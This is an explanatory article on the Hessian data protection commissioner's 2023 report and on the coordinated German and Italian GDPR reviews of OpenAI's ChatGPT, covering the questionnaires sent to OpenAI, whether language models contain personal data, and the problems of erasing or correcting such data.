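# The Hessian Data Protection Commissioner's 2023 Report and the German Review of ChatGPT

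## The Hessian commissioner and the power to supervise OpenAI in 2023

In 2023 Alexander Roßnagel, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse (HBDI in German), and several other German data protection authorities opened a review of the chatbot ChatGPT and of OpenAI, the US company that runs it. Roßnagel described the review in his annual report, the *Zweiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Sechster Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2023), the 52nd on data protection and the sixth on freedom of information. The review was still unfinished when the reporting year ended on 31 December 2023. Roßnagel had noticed features of the service that called for further critical questions, but he had neither found that OpenAI broke the law nor cleared the service.

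The commissioner's 2023 report is an activity report (Tätigkeitsbericht), which every supervisory authority must write each year under Article 59 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018. Article 59 and sections 15 and 89 of the Hessian data protection and freedom of information act together require the commissioner to submit the report to the state parliament and government and to suggest improvements. The commissioner must also make the data protection part available to the public, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues common guidance and settles disputes between national authorities. The Hessian parliament published the 2023 report as paper 21/27. The report informs parliament but imposes no obligations on companies, so it contained no decision that OpenAI could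 appeal.

ChatGPT takes up a small part of the report, which runs to more than 300 pages. In the twelfth of the 17 key points at the start, the HBDI mentions ChatGPT as the example that raised many new data protection questions about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content. Chapter 8.1 (pages 121 to 127) covers the subject in more detail, but most of it is about the technology and the law, and only a few short paragraphs describe the review. Roßnagel still counted work on AI, including the review, among his authority's main areas of work in 2023. The authority also handled 7,162 written matters and received 1,934 data breach notifications that year.

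### Who supervises a private company in Germany

Germany has no single data protection authority for private companies. Under section 40 of the Federal Data Protection Act, state authorities supervise them. The federal commissioner is mainly responsible for federal bodies, and in February 2023, for example, ordered the federal government's press office to stop running its Facebook page. A review of OpenAI therefore fell to the states, as Lutz Hasse, then the commissioner of Thuringia, said in the TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 14 April.

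Germany's state data protection authorities do not answer to state governments. In 2024, Oliver Stirböck, a Free Democrat in the Hessian parliament, asked the state government how it assessed OpenAI's replies to Roßnagel and what sanctions it planned. The interior minister, Roman Poseck, answered in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (Hessische Landesregierung, 2024) that only the commissioner checks whether companies comply, acts against unlawful processing and imposes sanctions. The government has no powers of inspection in this field. Poseck added that EU law makes the commissioner independent, so the government neither oversees nor instructs him.

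The federal government had given much the same answer a year earlier. Members of the AfD group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, asked whether it could block ChatGPT as, in their words, the Italian government had done. In Italy, too, an independent authority had acted. The government's reply of June 2023, *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (Bundesregierung, 2023), confirmed that OpenAI's processing of personal data was subject to the GDPR and the Federal Data Protection Act. It also stated that the competent independent data protection authorities were responsible for deciding whether to take measures against the company, and which ones. A minister therefore could not impose a ban on data protection grounds.

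To avoid contradicting each other, the independent federal and state authorities coordinate in the Data Protection Conference (Datenschutzkonferenz, DSK), which was still a voluntary association at the end of 2023. Its members had agreed in 2022 on rules for binding majority decisions, and a government bill would have given the Conference a statutory basis and made membership compulsory. The HBDI expected that the bill would not change how the members worked together. The Conference can therefore adopt a common position, sometimes over a member's objection, but it is not a supervisory authority. The individual authorities send questions to companies, issue orders and impose fines.

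Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of regulatory events, dates the opening of the Hessian investigation to 13 April 2023. A day later, Hasse described a review coordinated by the Conference, in which the authorities would first gather information and then evaluate it jointly. Hasse declined to give a legal assessment, saying that the rule of law required the facts first. Dieter Kugelmann, who headed the German authorities' AI task force, was blunter. The Decoder's *ChatGPT* reports that Kugelmann told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that OpenAI needed a legal basis for using personal data, including as training data, and that ChatGPT would face a ban without one. The authorities were still trying to establish whether OpenAI had such a basis.

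### Why no single authority led the case

A state authority such as the Hessian one would have had a much smaller role in supervising most large technology companies. The GDPR has a one-stop-shop procedure for companies that process data across several EU countries. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023) set out how it works. Under Article 56, the authority in the place of a company's main establishment becomes the lead authority. The main establishment is normally the place of the company's central administration in the EU, but if another establishment decides why and how to process the data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that one counts instead. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank runs its banking business from Frankfurt, so the Hessian authority supervises the data processing for that business, wherever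 the customers live.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which may object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB makes a decision that binds the lead authority. As the HBDI recounts, this happened in a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. The Irish authority, which leads on Meta, found that Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States broke the GDPR, and it intended to issue an order without a fine. The German authorities objected because the draft included no fine and left open what should happen to the data already transferred. The EDPB then instructed the Irish authority to impose a fine. In 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta 1.2 billion euros, the highest fine under the GDPR up to then, and Meta appealed. Roßnagel could influence that outcome only by objecting to the Irish draft. Hesse rarely leads a case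 itself. In 2023 his staff checked 562 European procedures to see whether Hesse was concerned or should lead, and it took the lead in four.

None of these rules applied to OpenAI in 2023, because its only seat was in the United States and it offered ChatGPT to people in the EU from there. Article 4(23) defines cross-border processing in two ways. In the first, a company has establishments in several member states. In the second, it has a single establishment in the EU, but what it does there substantially affects people in more than one member state. Both require an establishment in the EU. A company without one has no main establishment, so it has no lead authority, even if its service crosses borders. The law firm blog Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on personal data breach notification* (2022) explains that, after a data breach, such companies must therefore notify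 every authority in whose territory affected people live.

Two other articles explain why the GDPR applied to OpenAI and why Hesse could act. Article 3(2) of EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) extends the law to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Article 55 (*Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers*) makes each authority competent "on the territory of its own Member State". Article 56 would normally give the main role to a lead authority, but it did not apply because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. According to the HBDI, all European data protection authorities were therefore equally competent to examine whether OpenAI's processing was lawful.

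Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, it faced more supervisors than a competitor with an office in Dublin would have, and each could open its own case without waiting for another's draft decision. That gave Roßnagel a stronger legal position than he had against Meta. But the authorities could also reach contradictory decisions, a risk the German authorities tried to reduce through the Conference and the European ones through a ChatGPT task force at the EDPB. This arrangement lasted until OpenAI set up an establishment in Ireland.

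### What an authority can demand, order and fine

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every data protection authority the same powers, and its first paragraph lists the investigative ones. An authority can order a controller to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks. A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. The authority can also carry out audits and obtain access to the data and, within the limits of procedural law, to premises and equipment. The questions that Roßnagel sent to OpenAI in April and October 2023 were a mild use of these powers.

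The second paragraph lists the corrective powers. An authority can warn or reprimand a company, order it to bring its processing into line with the law or to correct or erase data, and suspend transfers of data to a country outside the EU. It can also restrict the processing temporarily or forbid it, which for an online service may amount to a ban. It can impose a fine as well. For the more serious class of infringements, which includes disobeying an authority's order, Article 83 caps the fine at 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

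On 5 December 2023 the European Court of Justice made fines somewhat easier to impose. It ruled, in a case about the German housing company Deutsche Wohnen, that an authority can fine a company directly. The company must be at fault, but the authority need not identify the employee responsible or show that the management knew. The HBDI expected this to help considerably, because authorities had previously needed searches and witness interviews to prove who did what inside a company. The change would matter even more for a company like OpenAI, whose offices and witnesses are in California.

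### The Italian order and the limits of enforcement

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, had used these powers quickly that spring. On 20 March 2023 a technical fault in ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the fault, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. According to the press release, which VareseNews (2023) reprinted, OpenAI had failed to inform users and other people whose data it collected and, above all, lacked a legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale.

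OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. It blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and offered to cooperate, as IRIS Legal Observations, a publication of the European Audiovisual Observatory, noted. The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority set its terms in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), a list of nine measures. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the authority would suspend its order once it had. The seven included:

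- a public notice explaining how OpenAI used personal data to train its algorithms;
- tools with which people could object to that use and have false data about them corrected or, where correction was technically impossible, erased;
- a new legal basis for training on users' data, which could be consent or legitimate interest but no longer the contract with the user;
- an age gate for users in Italy.

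The other two, a plan for verifying users' ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. ChatGPT was available in Italy again by 29 April, but the inquiry continued.

Hasse began his press release with the Italian order, and the trade press presented the German review as a follow-up. In chapter 8.1, Roßnagel attributed the review more broadly to the many open questions about generative AI. The Garante restricted the service first and negotiated the details afterwards, whereas the German authorities asked for information and left the service running. Article 58 allows both approaches. The Italian approach produced visible changes within a month, but it meant acting on a provisional view of facts that the Garante was still investigating.

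OpenAI complied with the Italian order, so the case does not show whether Italy could have enforced it. European inspectors have no powers in the United States, and the GDPR does not oblige American courts to collect fines for the Hessian commissioner. Against a company with no seat, staff or assets in the EU, an authority has to rely largely on the company's wish to keep its European customers and its reputation. That wish was evidently strong for OpenAI in 2023, but it may be weaker for a smaller provider with little business in Europe.

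In chapter 1.2, Roßnagel calls enforcement against international digital companies "very difficult" because they treat their own terms of service as worldwide rules and resist what they see as regional law. His examples are Facebook and Microsoft 365, where he sees small successes at most. Facebook and Microsoft both have large European subsidiaries, so the lack of an EU seat explains only part of the difficulty.

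When a provider would not change its practices, the German authorities turned to its customers. The federal and Saxon commissioners forbade public bodies to run Facebook pages, and both cases were before the courts at the end of 2023. In Hesse, Roßnagel pressed organisations that used Microsoft 365 to demand a supplementary agreement from Microsoft, and the education ministry, the universities and the chambers of commerce made such demands or supported them. The authorities could take the same approach to ChatGPT, since a Hessian company or public body that uses it for its own purposes can be responsible for the personal data it enters, wherever OpenAI is based.

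## The questions sent to OpenAI in April and October 2023

In chapter 8.1, Roßnagel wrote only that the authorities had asked OpenAI far-reaching questions. The authorities of Rhineland-Palatinate and Schleswig-Holstein gave more detail in their own annual reports. Several state authorities sent OpenAI a questionnaire of just over 40 questions in April 2023. OpenAI replied at the end of June, and the authorities sent 79 more questions in October.

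### The AI task force

The index of the Hessian report lists an AI task force under chapter 8.1, but the chapter does not mention one. The entry most likely refers to the Data Protection Conference's Taskforce KI, which was headed by Kugelmann, the commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate. He described its work in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2023* (2024). The task force had existed since 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its first year it drafted the Hambach Declaration on artificial intelligence and recommendations for designing AI systems that comply with data protection law.

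*Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024), the annual report of the Schleswig-Holstein authority (ULD), which chaired the Conference in 2023, explains the reason for the questionnaire. Many public bodies and companies were looking into uses for ChatGPT, and the task force wanted to understand how the chatbot worked and what happened to personal data, both when OpenAI trained the language model and when people used it.

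The task force had no power of its own to question OpenAI, so the state authorities wrote to the company themselves. Kugelmann said the joint work aimed to coordinate and harmonise the German proceedings. Marit Hansen, who heads the ULD, likewise recommended harmonised approaches, such as joint questionnaires, where several authorities are competent for one company (Hansen 2023, *AI and Data Protection*, slides for a summer school in Oslo).

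The EDPB's ChatGPT task force drew up its own list of questions. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, several national authorities put that list to OpenAI. It covered the legal basis, transparency, security, storage periods and people's rights, so it overlapped heavily with the German questionnaire.

### The April letters and the deadline

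According to Digital Policy Alert, Hesse announced on 19 April 2023, six days after opening its investigation, that it had demanded information from OpenAI. DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein* (2023) reports that the ULD published the questionnaire, also on 19 April, following a freedom of information request. Kugelmann dates his own letter to 20 April, so the text was public before at least one authority had sent it.

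It is not quite clear whether the letters were formal orders. Digital Policy Alert calls the Hessian letter an order, while the ULD calls it a request for information. Hansen's slides cite Article 58(1)(b) of the GDPR, the power to carry out data protection audits, rather than point (a), the power to order a company to provide information. OpenAI did answer, but the difference would have mattered if it had refused, because German authorities can enforce a formal order with penalty payments. Kugelmann's authority imposed 24 such payments in 2023.

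Hansen said in The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* that the authorities expected a reply by 11 June. That gave OpenAI a little over seven weeks, much longer than the Italian authority had allowed for a report on compliance. OpenAI answered at the end of June, about two weeks after the German deadline. Kugelmann mentions neither an extension nor a complaint about the delay.

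### What the authorities asked in April

The questions fell under eight headings: the principles of processing; lawfulness; people's rights and transparency; security and data protection by design and by default; the impact assessment; children and young people; transfers outside the EU; and use by other services or companies. Oliver Stirböck listed them in the preface to a parliamentary question that the Hessian state government answered in 2024. Hansen had shown almost the same list in Oslo in August 2023, so the headings date from the April text.

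According to DataGuidance, the authorities' questions covered four activities: collecting personal data from publicly accessible sources, using those data to train the model, storing personal data, and processing the data of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI therefore had to address its GDPR obligations to people who do not use ChatGPT separately from its obligations to users. A person whose name appears on a web page may never have opened ChatGPT, and so may have no account in which to change a setting.

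The authorities asked how ChatGPT complies with the GDPR's basic principles and how long OpenAI stores personal data. Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for a specified purpose, use no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and delete them when the purpose no longer requires them. A sufficient answer would give a storage period for each kind of data, or at least a rule for determining one, and would explain why training requires personal data.

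Accuracy is harder to deal with. Hansen's slides describe ChatGPT as "unreliable by design" for many of the uses under discussion, because a large language model is not a knowledge base. OpenAI would have to explain how a system that produces probable text, including text about real people, can meet a duty of accuracy. Article 5(2) places this burden more on OpenAI than on the authorities, because it requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

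**Lawfulness.** Article 6 permits processing only on one of six legal bases, including consent, a contract and legitimate interests. The authorities asked which ones OpenAI relied on, and a full answer would name one for each of the four activities. OpenAI can hardly rely on consent or a contract for data from websites, because it has no dealings with the people concerned.

Legitimate interests are then the obvious candidate for a legal basis, and Hansen asked on one slide whether that is always the answer. A company that chooses this basis must show that its interest is legitimate, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Those people can also object under Article 21, but Hansen questioned whether this opt-out is a real option in practice. People who do not know that a training set contains their data will not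 know to object.

The Hessian commissioner asked what OpenAI tells users about the data it collects. A privacy notice at registration can meet the duty to inform under Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers data a company obtains from the people themselves. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as websites. It exempts a company from informing each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public.

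The authorities also asked how people can exercise their rights to access, correction and erasure. A useful answer would address the user's account, the training data and the trained model separately. OpenAI can delete an account much as any online company can, but removing what a model has learned about a person is harder. Hansen's slides describe the effects of removal as "unclear" and treat "unlearning", meaning techniques that make a model lose particular training data, as a subject of research.

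Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that match the risk, and Article 25 requires a company to build data protection into a system and its default settings. The authorities had reason to ask about security because a technical fault in ChatGPT had prompted the Italian inquiry that spring. OpenAI would have to describe its safeguards against another such fault. It would also have to say, for example, whether it uses conversations for training by default.

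Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Hansen told The Journal that the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had done so. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The authorities would therefore need to see the document to check its contents, and its date to check that OpenAI wrote it before the launch.

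The law on transferring personal data from the EU to the United States changed between the two rounds of questions. In April 2023 the European Commission had no valid decision recognising US data protection as adequate, because the European Court of Justice had struck down the previous one in 2020. Companies that sent data there needed another instrument, such as standard contractual clauses, and often additional safeguards. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted a new decision, the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework. As LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz points out, it covers only American organisations that have certified themselves under it. From then on, OpenAI could give a sufficient answer by showing that it was certified, but without certification it still had to name another instrument.

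The authorities asked what other services or companies do with the data. Hasse had already said he needed to know about data being passed to third parties with commercial interests. Stirböck pointed to OpenAI's cooperation with Microsoft and SAP, which build its technology into their own products. For each partner, OpenAI would have to state who the controller is, because the controller must answer requests for access or erasure. It would also have to say whether data that people enter in a partner's product go back to OpenAI for training.

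### One question in full: users under 16

In its questions about children, Hesse asked what age limit OpenAI set, how it checked users' ages, and whether it obtained a guardian's consent for users under 16. The meaning of a yes or no answer on consent depends on the legal basis that OpenAI claims.

If OpenAI relies on consent, Article 8 of the GDPR applies to online services offered directly to children. Children can consent alone from the age of 16, and a parent or guardian must give or authorise consent for younger children. Member states may lower the limit to 13, but Germany has not. The company must also make reasonable efforts, given the available technology, to verify that the consent comes from the parent or guardian. If OpenAI relied on consent but answered that it had obtained none from parents or guardians, it would have no valid basis for processing the data of German users under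 16.

If OpenAI relies instead on its contract with the user, Article 8 no longer applies, and the same "no" would not in itself be a breach. But the GDPR does not affect national contract law. Under German law, minors from seven to 17 generally need their parents' agreement to enter into a contract, so OpenAI would have to explain how its contract with a 14-year-old was valid.

If OpenAI relies on legitimate interests instead, it must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned, with particular care under Article 6 where those people are children. OpenAI could hardly do this without some idea of how many children use the service.

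A sufficient answer would therefore state the age limit and the legal basis together, describe the age check, give some evidence of how well it works, and explain what happens to the data of a child whom OpenAI identifies later. A minimum age in the terms of service would show only that OpenAI had considered the matter. Stricter checks, however, would require OpenAI to collect more data about every user to establish who is a child, while Article 5 requires it to collect as little as possible.

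### OpenAI's reply

Kugelmann called OpenAI's reply cooperative and extensive, but still saw a need for more specific follow-up questions. The ULD was slightly more critical, finding the answers insufficient for an assessment under data protection law but a basis for deeper questions. The two accounts are compatible, since a long reply can leave the decisive points open. Neither authority quotes or summarises the answers, so the two reports do not show, for example, which legal basis OpenAI named or whether it handed over an impact assessment.

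The October questions are some indirect evidence of gaps in OpenAI's June answers. The authorities would have had little reason to ask again about how OpenAI corrects and erases data if it had already explained this fully. But they may also have returned to some subjects because they considered them the most important, regardless of what OpenAI had written.

### The 79 questions of October

The date of the second Hessian letter is uncertain. Digital Policy Alert lists it under 14 October 2023, but its description gives 24 October as the date Hesse announced it. The later date is more plausible for the announcement, since 14 October was a Saturday and Rhineland-Palatinate announced its own second round on 26 October. Hesse may have sent the letter some days earlier.

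IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023) attributes 79 questions to Rhineland-Palatinate, and the ULD reports that the supervisory authorities agreed on a second catalogue of 79 questions and sent it to OpenAI. Loschelder's *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), a law firm's newsletter, adds that Kugelmann developed the questionnaire and that several German authorities sent it. None of these three sources names Hesse as a sender, but Hesse wrote to OpenAI in the same month as part of the same coordinated review, so it very probably sent the same 79 questions.

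The second questionnaire was almost twice as long as the first and concentrated on fewer subjects. One was the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, such as information about a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. A good answer to the April question about the legal basis might not be enough for such data, because Article 9 forbids processing it unless one of the article's own exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might cover a politician's blog post about their own illness, but not a newspaper report or a neighbour's forum post about it. OpenAI would have to show how it distinguishes these cases in a very large body of text, or how it keeps sensitive data out.

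The authorities therefore also asked whether OpenAI properly recognises personal data in training and in use. Any filter for personal data depends on this. Hansen's slides on filtering refer to a public list of obscene words, which developers can use to remove unwanted vocabulary. Such a list is of little help with personal data, because whether a word is sensitive can depend on its context. The word "diabetes" is harmless in a medical textbook but sensitive in a sentence about a named person, so a filter has to recognise when the word is linked to a person.

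The ULD expected the answers about training to be particularly informative, because the measures a developer takes at that stage determine whether the model learns from personal or otherwise sensitive data. If OpenAI removed a person's data before training, questions about correction and erasure would mostly concern that person's chats and account. Otherwise, the person would have to rely on whatever OpenAI could do to the finished model. The authorities asked about that too, and covered the rights of access, correction and erasure in more depth than in April.

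The ULD did not expect the assessment to become easier, because developers kept adding functions and new methods of attack and legal problems kept appearing. Answers about one version of ChatGPT could soon be out of date. While the review continued, the task force worked on a guide for public bodies and small and medium-sized companies that wanted to use AI systems. The Conference published its guidance in May 2024. The ULD itself advised such users to start with applications that involve no personal data.

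## What the report says about generative AI and data protection law

In chapter 8.1, the HBDI explains how a large language model works, sets out four problems it creates for data protection law and advises organisations that want to use one. Most of the answers are tentative, because generative AI had only just become widely available.

### "Ludwig van Beethoven" in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. According to the HBDI, every sentence in the training text changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another. Hundreds of billions of parameters jointly capture which words tend to occur together and in what order. Unlike a conventional database, the model has no field where a clerk can look up, correct or delete a name.

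Roßnagel uses the name "Ludwig van Beethoven" as an example. In a text about classical music, the model calculates that "Ludwig" is a likely word, that "van" is extremely likely to follow it, and that "Beethoven" comes next. The network does not contain the full name literally, but it can reproduce it from the learned parameters.

Such probabilities can make reproduction very reliable. If the model gives "van" a probability of 99 percent after "Ludwig", and "Beethoven" 99 percent after "Ludwig van", it will complete the name after "Ludwig" about 98 times in 100. A system that always picks the most likely word will complete it every time. The GDPR does not protect dead people such as Beethoven, but the same mechanism can produce a living person's name together with a true or false statement about them.

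Roßnagel warns that generative AI systems can present false information convincingly, repeat prejudices from their training texts, and depend on copyrighted works or personal data that the developer had no right to use. He does not apply the last warning to OpenAI. The authorities had asked the company about its legal basis for training, but he does not assess that basis in chapter 8.1.

### The paragraph that ChatGPT wrote

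ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph under the heading "Datenschutzrechtliche Fragestellungen" (data protection questions). The HBDI discloses this only at the end of the chapter, where he also prints the prompt, a request for about ten lines for a data protection authority's activity report. Roßnagel found the result rather unspecific but not fundamentally wrong. ChatGPT had no information about his authority's work, but its statements about that work were general enough to be largely true.

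The paragraph written by the chatbot reads like the rest of the report and contains the chapter's only mention of purpose limitation and data minimisation, two of the basic principles in Article 5. Anyone citing the chapter could therefore mistake the chatbot's text for Roßnagel's view of those principles.

The authority's own analysis starts in the next paragraph and leaves a considerable gap by applying neither principle to language models. Ruschemeier (2025) explains in *Generative AI and data protection* that both principles are difficult to reconcile with how these models work, because developers build them for a wide range of purposes and train them on as broad a collection of text as they can.

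### Does a model contain personal data?

If a trained model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to storing or copying it, and nobody can demand that the developer erase anything from it. The HBDI asked whether a model stores the personal data from its training or processes them in some other way. Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing broadly, as any operation on personal data, including use and retrieval. Roßnagel therefore saw good reasons to apply the law, even though the model does not store the data in the conventional sense.

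The Hamburg data protection authority started from much the same technical account but reached the opposite conclusion. According to HmbBfDI's *Discussion Paper* (2024), a large language model stores no personal data. The paper gives the example sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). Software first cuts the text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, so the name becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model converts these into numbers and learns how they relate to one another. In Hamburg's view, the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" is information about the German language, not about a woman called Mia Müller. The authority contrasted such fragments with IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the European Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that belongs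 to one.

Researchers had nevertheless extracted training texts from models. The HmbBfDI replied that an output can match a training text by coincidence, and that attackers need expertise and access to the training data to tell the difference. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort, and German law may forbid such attacks. One research team put the cost of its 25 million queries at only 200 dollars, but the HmbBfDI objected that this left out the team's time and expertise and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text.

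A weakness of the argument from fragments is that the individual letters printed in a paper file also contain no information about Mia Müller, but the file as a whole does. Hamburg's best reply is that anyone can read the file, whereas no key can completely restore a model's training texts. That is true of the texts as a whole, but a model may well reproduce a single sentence about Mia Müller, which would be enough to cause her a problem.

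Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), which the board adopted that December, bases a model's anonymity on whether people can get personal data out of it. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even in coded form. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not, so that both likelihoods are insignificant given all the means reasonably likely to be used. This must hold for every person whose data the developer used, so a model that has memorised one person's data can fail the test.

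Under the EDPB test, authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and they may expect a public model to be more resistant to attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. The developer has to provide the evidence. If an authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability. The opinion does not say whether OpenAI's models pass the test.

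Other German authorities and lawyers were also divided. The Baden-Württemberg authority said in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from data in numerical form, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The law firm post VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* takes the middle position that a model contains only the few personal data it memorised because they occurred often in training, and that the prompt gives access to them. On this view, a model would contain Beethoven's name but probably not the name of someone mentioned on a single web page. However, frequency is only a rough guide to what a model memorises. Ruschemeier notes that models memorise duplicated texts most often, but that memorisation persists after developers remove some of the duplicates, and that larger models memorise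 more.

In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to the federal commissioner, the law professor Pesch (2025) wrote that researchers had extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant pre-trained models, and that a chatbot user could do so with a prompt as simple as "Who is ...". Pesch conceded that nobody could yet extract training data efficiently and systematically, and that little was known about how memorisation arises.

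Pesch also reported, citing two independent sources, that at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training, the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) had expressly given up its position. The authority's public statement from that time, *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), is less clear. In it, the authority told Facebook and Instagram users that models "irrevocably" incorporate training data and that nobody can currently remove the data's influence. This does not withdraw the 2024 paper, because a text can influence a model without remaining in it as personal data.

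In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of nine songs in reproducible form (LG München I (2025), case 42 O 14139/24). GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had brought the copyright case. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's outputs and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. The court considered it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics only as probability values.

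In July 2026 the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno. Whether the system stores songs was also a central question in that case, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026). The music news report *KI-Urteil* (2026) noted that the Suno judgment was not final and that OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

The OpenAI judgment undermines the argument that a model cannot contain a text because it consists only of probabilities. It does not settle the data protection question, because the test in copyright law is whether the model contains a reproduction of a work, while the test in the GDPR is whether information relates to an identifiable person. A short statement about someone is also harder to trace to the training data than a whole song, because it is more likely to be coincidental or invented. The court dismissed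 the lyricists' separate claims under personality rights. Roßnagel's cautious view of 2023 therefore still looks sound, and is closer to the EDPB's position than to Hamburg's.

### One erasure request

Suppose an old forum post falsely accuses Mia Müller of lying in court, and ChatGPT repeats the accusation. Müller, who has never used ChatGPT, asks OpenAI to erase the accusation. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure if, for example, OpenAI processed the data unlawfully.

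OpenAI can search its training texts for the post and delete it, so that future models do not learn from that copy. It can also delete its records of conversations in which the accusation appeared, although these may belong to other users' accounts. Neither step changes the existing model. The post helped adjust parameters that many other texts also adjusted, so there is no separate entry to remove. The HBDI expected that developers usually could not undo such connections completely.

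OpenAI could retrain the model without the post, but that would be very expensive for one request. The alternative is unlearning, which Pesch considers laborious but usually possible, despite what providers claim. However, removing one person's data this way can make it easier to extract other people's data from the model.

If Mia Müller asks for a correction instead, OpenAI again has no field to overwrite. The model calculates each answer afresh, so correcting one answer does not correct the next, as Ruschemeier points out. A request for access is not much easier to meet. OpenAI can search the training texts for her name and question the model, but the answers will depend on how it words the questions and may be made up.

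The HBDI suggests "AI alignment" as a possible solution. The term covers methods of steering AI systems to act in line with human goals, preferences or ethical principles. Developers could use these methods to at least prevent the model from reproducing unlawful content, either by influencing its training and outputs in advance or by changing outputs afterwards.

Blocking the answer could help Mia Müller a great deal, since she is harmed most when other people read the accusation. But it neither erases nor corrects the data behind the answer. The EDPB similarly says that measures on outputs can make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but may do nothing against someone who has direct access to the model. A filter can also fail if a user words the question differently. If it blocks her name, OpenAI has to keep the name on a list, and the filter will also affect every other Mia Müller.

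How much she can demand depends on whether the model stores her personal data, which is disputed. The HmbBfDI's 2024 paper limits her rights to the chatbot's inputs and outputs, so an effective filter might satisfy most of her request. If the model contains her data, her right to erasure extends to the model, and a filter only reduces the harm. Pesch believes that public models contain personal data but accepts that filters may adequately protect people in individual cases. If OpenAI refused her request, she could complain to a data protection authority.

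### Who answers for the data

Several organisations may handle data to produce a single answer. For example, one company develops a model, another builds a customer service chatbot on it, and a shop uses the chatbot to answer complaints. The HBDI has no doubt that developers and providers are responsible for developing and training the basic model. Beyond that, responsibility depends on the technical design and the contracts. There may be a single controller or several joint controllers, who decide together why and how to process the data. A company may also be a processor, which handles data on another's behalf.

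If the chatbot provider uses the shop's complaints only to draft replies on the shop's instructions, it is probably a processor. If it also trains its own model on them, it is acting for its own purpose and becomes a controller for that training. Pesch sees a case for joint responsibility even for processing that users carry out, because providers influence the answers by choosing the training data, while users can hardly see what went into the model.

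The Munich court, LG München I, dealt with a similar problem in copyright law. According to the headnotes of its judgment, it held the operators liable for the outputs because they control them. A user who provokes an infringing output may take over that control, but a simple prompt is not enough. Data protection authorities do not have to follow this reasoning, but the judgment makes it harder for a provider to argue that the user alone is responsible for an answer.

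Training on users' inputs raises a further problem, which the HBDI considered largely unresolved. Providers have good reason to do it, because models need new text and a system can adapt its answers to each person. But the inputs often contain personal data and can reveal a great deal about the user's life. Roßnagel thought it would be extremely problematic if a model learned such information and then passed it on to other users. OpenAI could repair the fault that exposed users' ChatGPT conversations in March 2023, but once a model has learned from a conversation, the user faces the same difficulty as Mia Müller.

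### Advice to companies and public bodies

The HBDI advised organisations to proceed cautiously and to choose a provider partly by whether it can give satisfactory answers about the problems above. It said that organisations with basic doubts about lawfulness, responsibility, users' data, people's rights or transfers outside the EU should not use the application until those doubts are resolved.

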